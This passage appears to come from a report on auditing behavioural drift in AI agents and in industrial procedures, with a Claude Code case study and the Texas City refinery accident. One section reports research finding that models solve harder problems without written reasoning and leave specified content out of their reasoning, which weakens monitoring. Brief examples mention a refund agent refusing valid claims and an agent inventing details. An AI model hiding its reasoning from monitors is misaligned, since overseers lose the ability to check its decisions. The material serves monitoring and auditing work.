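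The log also contains names, addresses and photographs. Dubois and colleagues include removing personal information as a step in preparing the logs, but removing too much can hide a problem. In the earlier example of an agent that refused valid claims from people who paid by gift card, deleting the payment method would have hidden the pattern. The shop can restrict access to the full records and replace each name with a code that still lets the auditor connect one customer's claims.

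### Written reasons that may not explain the decision

The reasons an agent states in its log entries are becoming less dependable as evidence of why it decided as it did. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, says that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who did the research behind that report, add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

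One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Refund claims are a different kind of task, but most take a person far less than 40 minutes, so a model may be able to decide one without writing down the reason for its decision. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

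*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, predicts that written reasoning will become harder to use for monitoring as models grow more capable. An auditor who compares an agent's stated reasons from before and after a model update may therefore find that the amount it writes down has changed, even if it decides claims the same way.

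The auditor can test a stated reason by changing the agent's inputs. In claim 6,412, the agent gave a possible manufacturing fault as its reason, but its memory contained the note about being generous. The auditor could replay that claim and similar ones many times, with and without the note. If the agent approves 70% of them with the note and 30% without it, the note influenced its decisions, even if the agent never mentioned it as a reason.

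## The Claude Code complaints of early 2026

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse, but Anthropic's own tests did not at first show a problem. Both sides later published dated evidence, so we can compare what one team found in its logs with the changes Anthropic knows it made.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Claude Code starts letting the model decide how long to reason |
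| Mid-February | In one team's logs, the agent starts reading fewer files per edit |
| 4 March | Anthropic lowers the default reasoning effort |
| 5–12 March | Claude Code gradually stops showing and storing the model's reasoning |
| 26 March | A bug starts removing earlier reasoning from some sessions |
| 2 April | Stella Laurenzo of AMD files a complaint |
| 6 April | Boris Cherny of Anthropic replies |
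| 7 April | Anthropic restores the higher effort |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the bug |
| 16–20 April | A new instruction limits the length of the agent's messages |
| 23 April | Anthropic publishes a postmortem, an account of what went wrong |

### Laurenzo's complaint

Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, filed her complaint on GitHub, where Claude Code's users report faults. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she and her collaborator Ben Vanik had been running more than 50 sessions at once to work on compilers and graphics drivers. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted her view that Claude could not "be trusted to perform complex engineering".

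Vanik posted the analysis behind the complaint as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four software projects, between 30 January and 1 April. The main measure is how many times the agent read a file for each edit it made:

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
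|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it can break the code around the edit. Vanik describes new code inserted between a function and the comment explaining it.

Claude Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, did the analysis itself. That matters less for reads and edits, which a program can count without judgement, but the counts could include duplicates. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of another project's Claude Code logs, found that the files often repeat earlier events when the software compacts a session (shortens its history), and removed the repeats using each event's unique identifier. Vanik mentions removing duplicates from the count of requests to the model, but not from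 the count of tool calls. Duplicates would distort reads per edit only if the logs repeated reads and edits at different rates.

The baseline is also small. The 6.2% in the table represents 72 edits, so the agent made only about 1,160 edits in the first period, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the others. Most of Vanik's January work is missing because Claude Code deleted the logs. Vanik warned in *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, that Claude Code deletes session logs after 20 days by default. By the time of the complaint, most users who suspected a change in February had no earlier logs to compare.

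### The script that caught evasive phrases

Vanik also wrote a script that ran whenever the agent tried to stop working. If the agent's last message contained a phrase such as "should I continue" or "good stopping point", the script prompted it to continue. Vanik reports that this happened 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before that.

The count of zero before 8 March is strong evidence only if the script was already running then, and Vanik doesn't say when he created it. He writes that he added every phrase after a specific incident and that the script was unnecessary during the good period, so he probably wrote it after the trouble began. If so, it never fired earlier because it didn't exist yet. He could have made a fair comparison by searching the agent's February messages for the same phrases.

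The published figures also don't add up to 173. They total 149 by category and 176 by day. The script matches phrases regardless of meaning, so it would count "I fixed the existing bug" as evasion. The total isn't adjusted for how much the agent was used, although Vanik's team ran more sessions in March than in February. The script fired 43 times on the busiest day and twice on the quietest day listed.

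Once installed, the script became part of the harness. It made the agent continue working when the agent would otherwise have stopped, which could affect the number of edits and interruptions in the later logs.

### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, replied on 6 April that a new setting hid the model's reasoning from users without affecting the reasoning itself. The setting also kept the reasoning out of the logs on users' computers, so a model that analysed those logs might wrongly infer that the reasoning had not happened.

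Cherny agreed that two other changes had affected reasoning. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic made "adaptive thinking" the default, in which the model varies how long it reasons. On 3 March (4 March in the later postmortem), it lowered the default effort to medium. Cherny said that users had seen a message in the program about this change and could opt out. Fortune (2026) reported that many users still complained that Anthropic had not highlighted it.

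The format of the logs began to change within a day or two after the effort setting did. On 5 March, 1.5% of the reasoning blocks in Vanik's logs had no visible text. By 8 March the share was 58%, and from 12 March it was 100%. A chart of visible reasoning would have shown a drop to zero within a week even if the model had reasoned as before.

### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

Vanik's analysis partly gets around this problem. Each reasoning block has a signature, a string of characters that stays in the log even when the text is hidden. As McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, explains, the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form, and only Anthropic has the key. Longer reasoning produces a longer signature. In 7,146 blocks that still had visible text, the correlation between the two lengths was 0.971. The published estimates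 follow a simple rule:

estimated characters of reasoning ≈ 0.38 × characters in the signature

The median estimate was about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March.

These figures partly answer Cherny's objection, because most of the fall came in February, when all the reasoning was still visible, so hiding the text can't have caused it. Vanik attributes the drop in quality to shorter reasoning and says that hiding the text kept users from noticing that the reasoning was shorter. But Vanik also reports that quality dropped precisely when the hiding was rolled out, and the estimated length hardly changed between early March and the end of that rollout.

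The estimate is less certain after 12 March, because all the blocks used to check the rule had visible text. If Anthropic changed the signatures when it hid the reasoning, outsiders might not be able to tell. A user could check by using the setting Cherny mentioned to turn the visible text back on in some sessions, then comparing the text with the signatures. An auditor who expects a log format to change should record some sessions in both formats before relying on the new one.

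The proxy also measures the length of each reasoning block, not how often the model reasons. The median falls if the model splits the same reasoning into more blocks, but it may not change at all if the model skips reasoning on some turns, because those turns have no blocks to measure.

Cherny found this second pattern in five transcripts from another user. He reported that every request had used high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. He said the agent had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, including a version number and a list of software packages, but was correct on turns with deep reasoning. He suggested switching off adaptive thinking while Anthropic investigated, but the user soon reported similar failures with it off. Five transcripts are too few to show how common the problem was, but an auditor could track it by charting the share of turns without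 any reasoning.

Vanik's analysis also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, but the increase in hourly variation behind this claim comes from two hours of the day with few blocks. After 8 March, the median signature was 8.8 times as long in the hour with the longest median as in the hour with the shortest, compared with 2.6 times before. The hour with the longest median, 1 a.m., contained only 13 blocks, and the next, 6 a.m., contained 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before.

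### Anthropic's postmortem

vibecodehq reports that when a user asked Cherny to confirm that he knew of no internal changes that could have caused the decline, he replied "Confirmed". Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April identified three changes, all of them in the software around the model. LeadDev quotes a technology executive who welcomed the account but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

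Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown that the model was slightly less capable but much faster at medium effort. Anthropic had judged this loss acceptable, but many users disagreed. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, the day after Cherny defended the lower one.

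The bug of 26 March came from a change meant to save money. When a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear its older reasoning once. Instead, it cleared older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent could still see its earlier edits but not why it had made them, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored input, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

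On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had tested the instruction internally for weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests with individual lines of the system prompt removed, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

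Of the three changes, only the lower effort and the reasoning bug overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April. They affected different sessions, so users had inconsistent experiences, and Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. None of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April. If an agent had performed just as badly that week, its user would have had good evidence of some other cause, but Laurenzo's logs end on 1 April.

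Anthropic's tests failed to reproduce the bug for several reasons. It occurred only after a long pause, which a short automated test is unlikely to include. Many employees used versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one. An internal experiment with message handling also made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews as well as several kinds of test. After complaints led Anthropic to look for the bug, the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

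Other developers have the same gap in their testing. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined Qwen Code CLI, another coding agent, and found that harness changes had caused large drops in quality. Two releases increased token use by 139% and 182% but passed every automated check. The project had more than 300 tests of whether the software worked, but none ran the agent on representative coding tasks.

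Anthropic promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more employees use the public version. During a gradual rollout, an auditor can also use the people who don't yet have the change as a control group.

### Why the agent read less from February

The three changes can't explain most of what Laurenzo's team recorded. These are the weekly figures behind the averages:

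| Week beginning | File reads per edit |
|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 |
| 2 February | 6.3 |
| 9 February | 5.2 |
| 16 February | 2.8 |
| 23 February | 3.2 |
| 2 March | 2.5 |
| 9 March | 2.2 |
| 16 March | 1.7 |
| 23 March | 2.0 |
| 30 March | 1.6 |

The number of reads per edit had roughly halved by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the effort. The reasoning bug could have affected only the last week of the logs, and the word limits came after the logs ended.

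Lower effort may not even explain the smaller decline in March. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) ran a later model, Opus 4.8, in Claude Code on 110 tasks, twice at each of four effort levels:

| Effort | Reading and exploring actions | File changes | Reads per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14.4 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Medium | 17.8 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Extra high | 27.1 | 8.3 | 3.3 |

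At lower effort the agent read less, but it also made fewer changes, so the ratio fell by only about 11% from extra high to medium effort. In Laurenzo's logs, the ratio fell by more than a third between the second half of February and the weeks after 8 March. Opus 4.6 may respond to effort differently, and the experiment's tasks differed from Laurenzo's, but the results make lower effort an unlikely explanation for a fall of that size.

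Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better. Anthropic made it the default on 9 February, Cherny accepted that it affected reasoning, and the estimated length of reasoning fell by about two thirds that month. But the user who wrote the analysis said on Hacker News that the problem persisted with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking off. He did not say when he chose those settings, so he may not have been using them in February. Another user reported that the same settings restored the earlier quality but used up tokens 40% faster. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

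A change of model is another possible cause. If the team switched to Opus 4.6 when it came out, part of the baseline came from an older model. A new model may need to read less, or read more in each call, without making worse edits. Reads per edit is an indirect measure of quality, and the analysis doesn't count how many edits were wrong. The rise in interruptions suggests the user was less satisfied, though he may also have started watching the agent more closely.

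The team's work also changed. Vanik writes that he ran one to three sessions at a time in February, on two parts of a compiler project, and then five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Suppose a review session involves 40 reads and 2 edits, and a session writing new code involves 30 reads and 15 edits. With equal numbers of each, the agent reads 4.1 times per edit. With four writing sessions for every review, the figure drops to 2.6, even though the agent behaves the same way in each kind of session. The March expansion came too late to cause the February fall in reads per edit, but the kind of work may already have changed by then. Comparing only sessions of the same kind would help separate a change in the agent from a change in the work.

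One commenter on Hacker News suggested that the agents had damaged the code they were working on. The team had merged 191,000 lines in one weekend, and poor code might lead an agent to look for quick fixes. Other users said they had seen no decline, including some who always told the agent to research and plan before editing. Their experience is compatible with a change in how much the agent reads by default.

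The size of the expansion is unclear. Vanik lists 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, and attributes much of the increase to failed work and repeated attempts. But his percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls by 12 February, more than ten for each request listed for the whole month. The February records are probably incomplete, as he says the January ones are. His estimate that costs rose 122-fold therefore can't show how much work the agent wasted.

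The logs are good evidence that the agent behaved differently in this team's sessions from mid-February, but they can't show why. Anthropic's evidence for the three changes and their dates is strong, because the company could inspect its own code and undo each change, but it doesn't explain the February decline. It also doesn't explain why a Hacker News user saw the same decline in Opus 4.6 through GitHub's Copilot, since Anthropic found no fault in the model's direct interface.

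A control group could have settled more of these questions. Users who had chosen high effort themselves before 4 March kept it, so Anthropic could have compared them with users on the default, before and after that date. Laurenzo's team could have restored its early February code and repeated some of the same tasks with adaptive thinking on and off. If Claude had read much less with it on, that would have supported adaptive thinking as the cause, which is the explanation that best fits the dates.

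### Methods that could have caught the changes

| Change | Time in force | Suitable check | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 34 days | Record the effort level of every request | None |
| Reasoning bug | 15 days | Resume test sessions after more than an hour | Until the next test |
| Word limits | 4 days | Compare each system prompt with the last one, then test the new lines | Same day for the wording; much longer for its effect |

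An auditor without a record of the effort setting could look for its effects. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, the agent inspected its changes after its last edit in 67% of runs at extra high effort, but only 24% at medium. This measure is far more sensitive to effort than reads per edit. If the rate at high effort had been 45%, an auditor would need about 80 sessions from before the change to medium and 80 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop to 24%. A team as busy as Laurenzo's could collect that many in a day or two.

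The reasoning bug showed up in users' bills. After a pause, the first request normally has to process the session's history again, but later requests can reuse it from storage at a lower price. With the bug, later requests kept having to reprocess the history too. A chart of how much input each session reused after a pause would probably have shown this within days, without anyone having to judge the code's quality.

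The word limits were the hardest change to detect from results. If the 3% drop was from 60% of tasks solved to 57%, an auditor would need about 4,200 runs with the new lines and 4,200 without them for an 80% chance of detecting it. Running the same tasks in both conditions would reduce the number of runs needed. A company that controls its own system prompt can at least see when the wording changes and test the new version before release.

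MarginLab already had an independent tracker that ran the latest version of Claude Code on a set of programming tasks every day, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. During the dispute, a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the tracker showed no problem. But with about 50 tasks a day and a success rate of 60%, chance alone can move a day's score by 14 points in either direction. Even the combined results from the four days the word limits lasted have a margin of error of nearly 7 points. The tracker also could not have triggered the reasoning bug unless it left sessions idle for more than an hour.

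A CUSUM of Laurenzo's weekly figures would have started from a falling baseline, because the first three values were 21.8, 6.3 and 5.2. Several months of earlier logs might have shown whether 6.6 reads per edit was normal for this team or unusually high.

MarginLab started its tracker because three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic had reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes how some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system sometimes picked worse responses than it should have. A copy of the postmortem at learn-anthropic dates the routing bug to 5 August, when it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% on 31 August.

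As in 2026, several faults overlapped. InfoQ (2025) reports that the first complaints looked like normal variation. Users also suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company as saying that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

Unlike the 2026 changes, the 2025 faults were in the systems that serve the model, so an endpoint probe could reach them. A probe sending one request an hour would have hit the routing bug about once every five days at first, and about four times a day at the bug's peak.

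## Why plant operators move away from written procedures

Claude Code changed when Anthropic altered the software around the model. In a refinery, the written procedures may stay the same for years while operators gradually change how they work. Safety researchers have studied this problem for decades because it can contribute to fatal accidents.

Process industries, such as refineries, chemical plants, and oil and gas sites, handle large quantities of often flammable or toxic material. A board operator monitors temperatures, pressures and liquid levels from a control room and adjusts valves by computer, while outside operators work on the equipment itself. Starting up a unit is one of the riskiest jobs, because conditions are unstable and operators control more of the process by hand.

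A procedure lists the steps for one job, such as starting up a unit or switching from one pump to another. US regulations require companies to provide written procedures for start-ups, shutdowns, and normal, temporary and emergency operation. In Chemical Processing's *Properly Handle Abnormal Situations* (2013), the consultant Peter Bullemer says company policies typically require operators to always follow procedures, but often don't specify whether operators must have the document in hand or may work from memory. Most plants leave that choice to the operator, who may need to know dozens of procedures.

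Procedural drift is the growing gap between a written procedure and what people do. An auditor measures an agent's drift against the agent's earlier decisions, but measures procedural drift against a document. The gap can therefore grow because workers change what they do, or because the company installs new equipment without updating the document.

### Pressure towards the limits of safe operation

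The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) explains that she used it for a gradual process in which people come to accept a departure from the rules because it seems to do no harm. The departure then becomes normal, and people may go further. Engineers had found erosion on the rubber seals of the booster rockets in 14 of the 24 missions before Challenger broke apart in 1986. NASA had classified the seals as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, but after each successful flight the damage seemed more acceptable.

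*Rasmussen and practical drift* describes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's 1997 model of why organisations tend to move in this direction. In the model, an organisation has to stay within three limits. It fails financially if it produces too little, its workers cannot cope if they have too much to do, and it has accidents if it takes too many risks. Managers try to cut costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation.

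Suppose a procedure requires an operator to walk out and check a valve before every start-up, and the check takes 20 minutes. The valve is in the wrong position once in 500 start-ups, and the plant has four start-ups a year. A crew that skips the check saves 20 minutes each time and would wait an average of 125 years for the valve to cause trouble. Nobody on the crew is likely to learn from experience that the check matters.

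The limit of safe operation can also move, for instance when a company introduces new technology. A practice that used to be safe may then become dangerous even if the workers don't change what they do.

### Evidence from research papers, interviews and incident reports

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in 2021, found 147 papers, and kept 33 about safety in high-risk industries. Fourteen of the 33 concerned healthcare and nine concerned energy or the process industries. Seven factors came up repeatedly: growing used to risk, pressure to produce, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of bad consequences, and how organisations respond to early warnings. Eight of the nine energy and process papers discussed people growing used to risk, compared with three of the 14 healthcare papers.

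These counts show which factors researchers write about, but not how often each one leads workers to depart from a procedure. Most of the papers were theoretical or relied on case studies and existing accident reports, and one researcher did all the coding. The search terms were variants of "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization", so the review would have missed many papers that explain departures in other ways.

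Interviews with workers provide more direct evidence. For *Investigating written procedures in process safety* (Sasangohar, Peres and colleagues, 2018), researchers from Texas A&M University interviewed 72 people at nine sites in six countries and on an offshore drilling vessel. The sites belonged to five companies and included refineries, chemical plants and an electricity company. About half of the workers complained that procedures were outdated, and about half that they contained too much information. One had a 50-page procedure that he thought could be 10 pages.

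Workers at two sites said procedures are "written in blood", because companies tend to change them only after something goes wrong. Each incident adds new warnings and checks, but often nobody removes the old ones. Corrections could take from a few days to three years. One worker waited almost a year for the company to process four procedures he had written, and by then seven people had approved text that no longer matched what he wrote.

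Workers relied on procedures most for rare tasks, and used them less as they gained experience or repeated a task. Most said they used procedures partly because they feared punishment or losing their jobs. The companies had given the researchers access as part of efforts to improve their procedures, and managers helped select some of the workers, so conditions elsewhere may be worse.

Peres, Smith and Sasangohar (2020), in *Worker-centered investigation of issues with procedural systems*, recruited 20 workers through a staffing agency on the US Gulf Coast to reach a broader group. Of the 18 who answered a question about their own behavior, 11 said they departed from procedures and seven said they never did. But nine of the 11 who answered a question about their colleagues said that others departed from procedures. Some workers were probably reluctant to admit their own departures.

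The effect of experience was less clear in this group. Five of 15 workers said they used procedures less than they once had, five said they used them more, and five reported no change. Some of those who used them more said they had come to understand why procedures mattered. The sample is too small to show which pattern is most common, but it gives reason to doubt that experienced workers always rely less on procedures.

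Bullemer describes an analysis of 32 incident reports from the process industries, in which failures to use procedures effectively made up 8% of all root causes. That figure is a share of root causes, not of incidents. The analysis identified 70 root causes related to procedures, an average of more than two per report.

### Shortcuts and outdated documents

One explanation for procedural drift is that workers take shortcuts and nobody stops them. In the Gulf Coast interviews, seven of 16 workers gave saving time as a reason for departing from procedures, and six mentioned experience. Several said their immediate supervisors had pressed them to work faster than the procedure allowed. No workers in the earlier studies reported such pressure, perhaps because they were speaking at their own workplaces.

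Research from other industries fits this explanation too. Sedlar and colleagues cite a study in which train drivers under pressure to run on time changed how they interpreted signals, which let trains move faster but made drivers more likely to pass a stop signal. Supervisors may also ignore shortcuts that raise production, so workers learn that the company rewards results, however they achieve them.

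The other explanation is that the document no longer fits the work and people adapt sensibly. Five of the 16 Gulf Coast workers said equipment faults sometimes made a step physically impossible. For example, a procedure may require a pipe that is out of service. The complaints about outdated documents in the larger study also support this explanation, as does research in hospitals, where staff skip barcode checks when the scanners don't work.

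A company needs to know which explanation applies, because strict enforcement could prevent dangerous shortcuts but also force workers to follow bad instructions. Some of the Gulf Coast workers saw procedures as protection, since managers couldn't blame them for following a document even if they knew it was wrong, so perfect compliance in such a plant would be a poor sign of safety.

The two explanations can also reinforce each other. An operator who finds three wrong steps in a procedure has good reason to doubt the other 20, including a check that seems pointless but prevents a fire. Departures that began as sensible corrections can then make shortcuts seem normal.

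Neither explanation covers every failure. Of the 70 procedure-related causes in Bullemer's analysis, 40 arose during abnormal situations. In 35 of those 40, workers did not know the right response, did not notice that something was abnormal, or did not understand the effect of a step. The main problem in those cases was a lack of knowledge, whether or not the workers also wanted to save time.

### The start-ups at Texas City

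On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the accident and also examined computer records from earlier start-ups of the unit involved. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), therefore includes something close to an audit of a whole period. It covers 19 start-ups between April 2000 and March 2005, including the one that ended in the accident.

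The accident began in a 170-foot distillation tower that separated a flammable liquid called raffinate into lighter and heavier parts. The procedure required operators to fill the bottom of the tower until the level gauge read 50%, or about 6.5 feet, and then leave the outlet valve on automatic to keep the liquid at that level. The gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, so once the liquid rose above about nine feet, operators had no easy way to tell how much was inside.

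| What the records showed | Start-ups out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Liquid rose above the gauge's range | 15 |
| Liquid stayed above the range for more than an hour | 8 |
| Pressure went above the alarm limit | 14 |
| Both level and pressure stayed within these limits | 1 |

Only one start-up stayed within both limits. The other 18 broke at least one, and 11 of them must have broken both, because the figures for level and pressure add up to 29. BP had not investigated any of the 18 before the accident.

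The operators had a reason for overfilling the tower. The liquid level swung during start-ups, and too low a level could badly damage a furnace. Operators told CSB that they often kept the level high and controlled the outlet valve by hand to reduce this risk. The alarm records support their account. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm went off 65 times and stayed on for more than 50 hours in total, while the low-level alarm went off nine times and stayed on for just over five hours.

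This looks more like adaptation than laziness, but the operators knew only part of the danger. BP's list of safe operating limits gave no maximum liquid level for the tower. The procedure also did not advise operators on how to handle the swings or tell them to compare how much liquid was entering the tower with how much was leaving.

The limit of safe operation had also fallen. In 2003 BP lowered the pressure at which the tower's relief valves opened from about 70 pounds per square inch to about 40, because of corrosion, but its document on safe limits still gave the old figure. A pressure of 50, previously too low to open the valves, would now release flammable vapour. Two start-ups between then and the accident probably did so.

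On the night before the explosion, an operator filled the tower to the top of the gauge's range. The day shift resumed the start-up and, after a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, added liquid for three hours without letting any out. The gauge had the wrong calibration for the heated liquid, so it showed the level falling to about eight feet when the liquid had reached 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed. The ordinary high-level alarm had been on since the night shift, but operators expected that because they routinely overfilled the tower.

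Liquid then overflowed from the tower, opened the relief valves and shot out of a stack. The vapour ignited, and everyone who died was in or near work trailers close by.

These totals show that operators regularly departed from the procedure, but not whether they did so more often over the five years. Overfilling may have been part of the baseline from the start, like the refund agent's gift-card refusals. An auditor would therefore have needed to compare the start-ups with the procedure, and then ask whether the procedure itself was safe.

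The counts also depend on definitions. In its preliminary findings, CSB (2005) reported excess liquid in 13 of 16 earlier start-ups. The final report uses a longer list and gives two figures, 18 and 14, for how many start-ups had large swings in level.

### Why nobody acted on the records

Managers could have looked at these records at any time, but engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they did not know about the departures. BP had a computer program that was supposed to report how often and for how long equipment ran outside its limits, but nobody had ever switched on its reporting feature. Even if someone had, the program would not have flagged the overfilling, because BP had not entered an upper limit for the tower's level.

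The paperwork also made the plant's practices look better than they were. Managers certified every year that the start-up procedure was complete and up to date, although it did not reflect changes to the equipment. BP's policy required a hazard review before anyone changed a procedure, but managers let operators write "not applicable" beside a step and continue in another way. During the fatal start-up, a trainee signed off many steps on his trainer's orders without knowing whether anyone had done them. According to CSB's preliminary findings, managers also turned away technicians who had come to check instruments, then signed off the tests as if they had taken place.

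BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, had missed other warnings. The stack that released the liquid in 2005 had been involved in eight serious incidents since 1994, and the companies had investigated only three. Three of the eight did not appear in any database, so CSB had to reconstruct the history from interviews, logbooks, environmental reports and fire department records. In one of the eight incidents, in 1994, another tower in the same unit had overfilled while a faulty gauge misled the operators.

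After the accident, BP emphasised that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion, which is probably true because they told operators to open the outlet valve. But the CSB argued that managers had tolerated departures from the procedures and left them out of date, which taught operators to treat them as guidance. Shortcut-taking fits the false sign-offs, but the outdated procedures better fit the overfilling. The outlet valve was closed because of poor communication, made worse by bad instruments and, in the CSB's view, fatigue. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

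### Departures that did no harm

Accident investigators usually study the days when something went wrong, so they can't tell how often the same departures did no harm. Suppose a company has 1,000 start-ups and ten accidents, and investigators find that the crew skipped a certain check before nine of the accidents. The check looks vital, but its importance depends on how often crews skipped it on all the other occasions:

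| Start-ups without the check | Accident rate without the check | Accident rate with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 9/500 = 1.8% | 1/500 = 0.2% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 9/900 = 1.0% | 1/100 = 1.0% |

If crews skipped the check half the time, accidents were nine times as common without it. If they skipped it 90% of the time, accidents were equally common with and without it. The ten accident reports would be the same in both cases. The analysis of 32 incident reports has this limitation, and so do many of the case studies that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed.

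The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that people may depart from procedures just as often before a safe outcome as before an accident. Investigators who already know the outcome can easily find a departure and treat it as the cause. Another researcher, Erik Hollnagel, goes further and describes most departures as a drift towards success, as people learn to handle conditions that the procedure's writers did not foresee.

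CSB's work on Texas City is unusual because it includes the uneventful start-ups. The liquid rose above the gauge's range in 15 of the 19 start-ups, so a randomly chosen start-up had a 79% chance of being one of them. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence that overfilling was dangerous. CSB's physical reconstruction of how the liquid filled the tower and opened the relief valves is stronger evidence. CSB also found that the level had never risen as high in any earlier start-up. Routine overfilling made the accident easier to miss, but this common departure from procedure led to disaster only when combined with a closed outlet valve and faulty instruments.

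## How process plants check that procedures are followed

BP's computers recorded every start-up at Texas City, but the refinery's engineers and supervisors did not know that operators were departing from the procedure. A plant can look for departures by watching people work, auditing documents, or comparing computer records with the written steps. Each method misses some departures, and some methods check little more than the paperwork.

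### Watching operators and talking through a task

Companies often tell the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), that their operators follow written procedures. HSE's *Revitalising procedures* responds with two questions, "Do they?" and "How do you know that they do?" A supervisor can find out most directly by standing beside the operator with the procedure and noting every step the operator skips, adds or does out of order.

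For jobs that happen too rarely for this, a reviewer can use a walk-through, in which the operator takes them to the equipment and explains each step without carrying it out. HSE suggests asking operators whether they always do the job that way, and looking at their "black books", the private notes many of them carry, which may contain a quicker method or a correction that never reached the official document.

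*The Offshore Management of Human Factors Inspection Guide* (HSE, 2021) has inspectors examine one or two critical tasks per visit, first in the office and then at the equipment. HSE also expects managers and supervisors to run their own compliance checks and act on the results.

An operator who usually skips a check may perform it when a supervisor is watching, and a walk-through shows only what the operator says they do. Observation and walk-throughs are therefore better for finding out why people depart from a procedure than for measuring how often they do.

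### Certification and compliance audits

The US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to plants with large quantities of certain toxic or reactive chemicals, and to most processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the text published by the US workplace safety regulator, sets these intervals:

| Duty | Interval |
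|---|---|
| Review operating procedures | As often as necessary |
| Certify that procedures are current and accurate | Every year |
| Give operators refresher training | At least every three years |
| Audit compliance with the rule | At least every three years |
| Update the analysis of the plant's hazards | At least every five years |

The latest amendment OSHA lists is from February 2013. A July 2025 copy of *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations has the same wording on annual certification.

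The annual certificate covers only the written procedures, so it doesn't show whether operators follow them. In a letter interpreting the rule, OSHA (1994) said that a company may certify its procedures without a yearly review if it has added all formally approved changes to them and determined that nothing else has changed. The second condition is weak because nobody files a form when operators gradually change how they work. A company that looks only at its forms will therefore conclude that nothing has changed.

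The three-year audit goes further, because the company must verify that people are following the procedures and practices the rule requires. At least one auditor must know the process, but the rule doesn't require any of them to come from outside the company. The company must respond to every finding and keep its two most recent audit reports. Two reports cover about six years, so evidence of a slower change may already be gone.

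### Management of change

The same rule requires companies to assess most changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, facilities and procedures before making them. The industry calls this management of change. Companies must consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last, who has to authorise it and which procedures need revising. They must also train the affected workers before the unit restarts.

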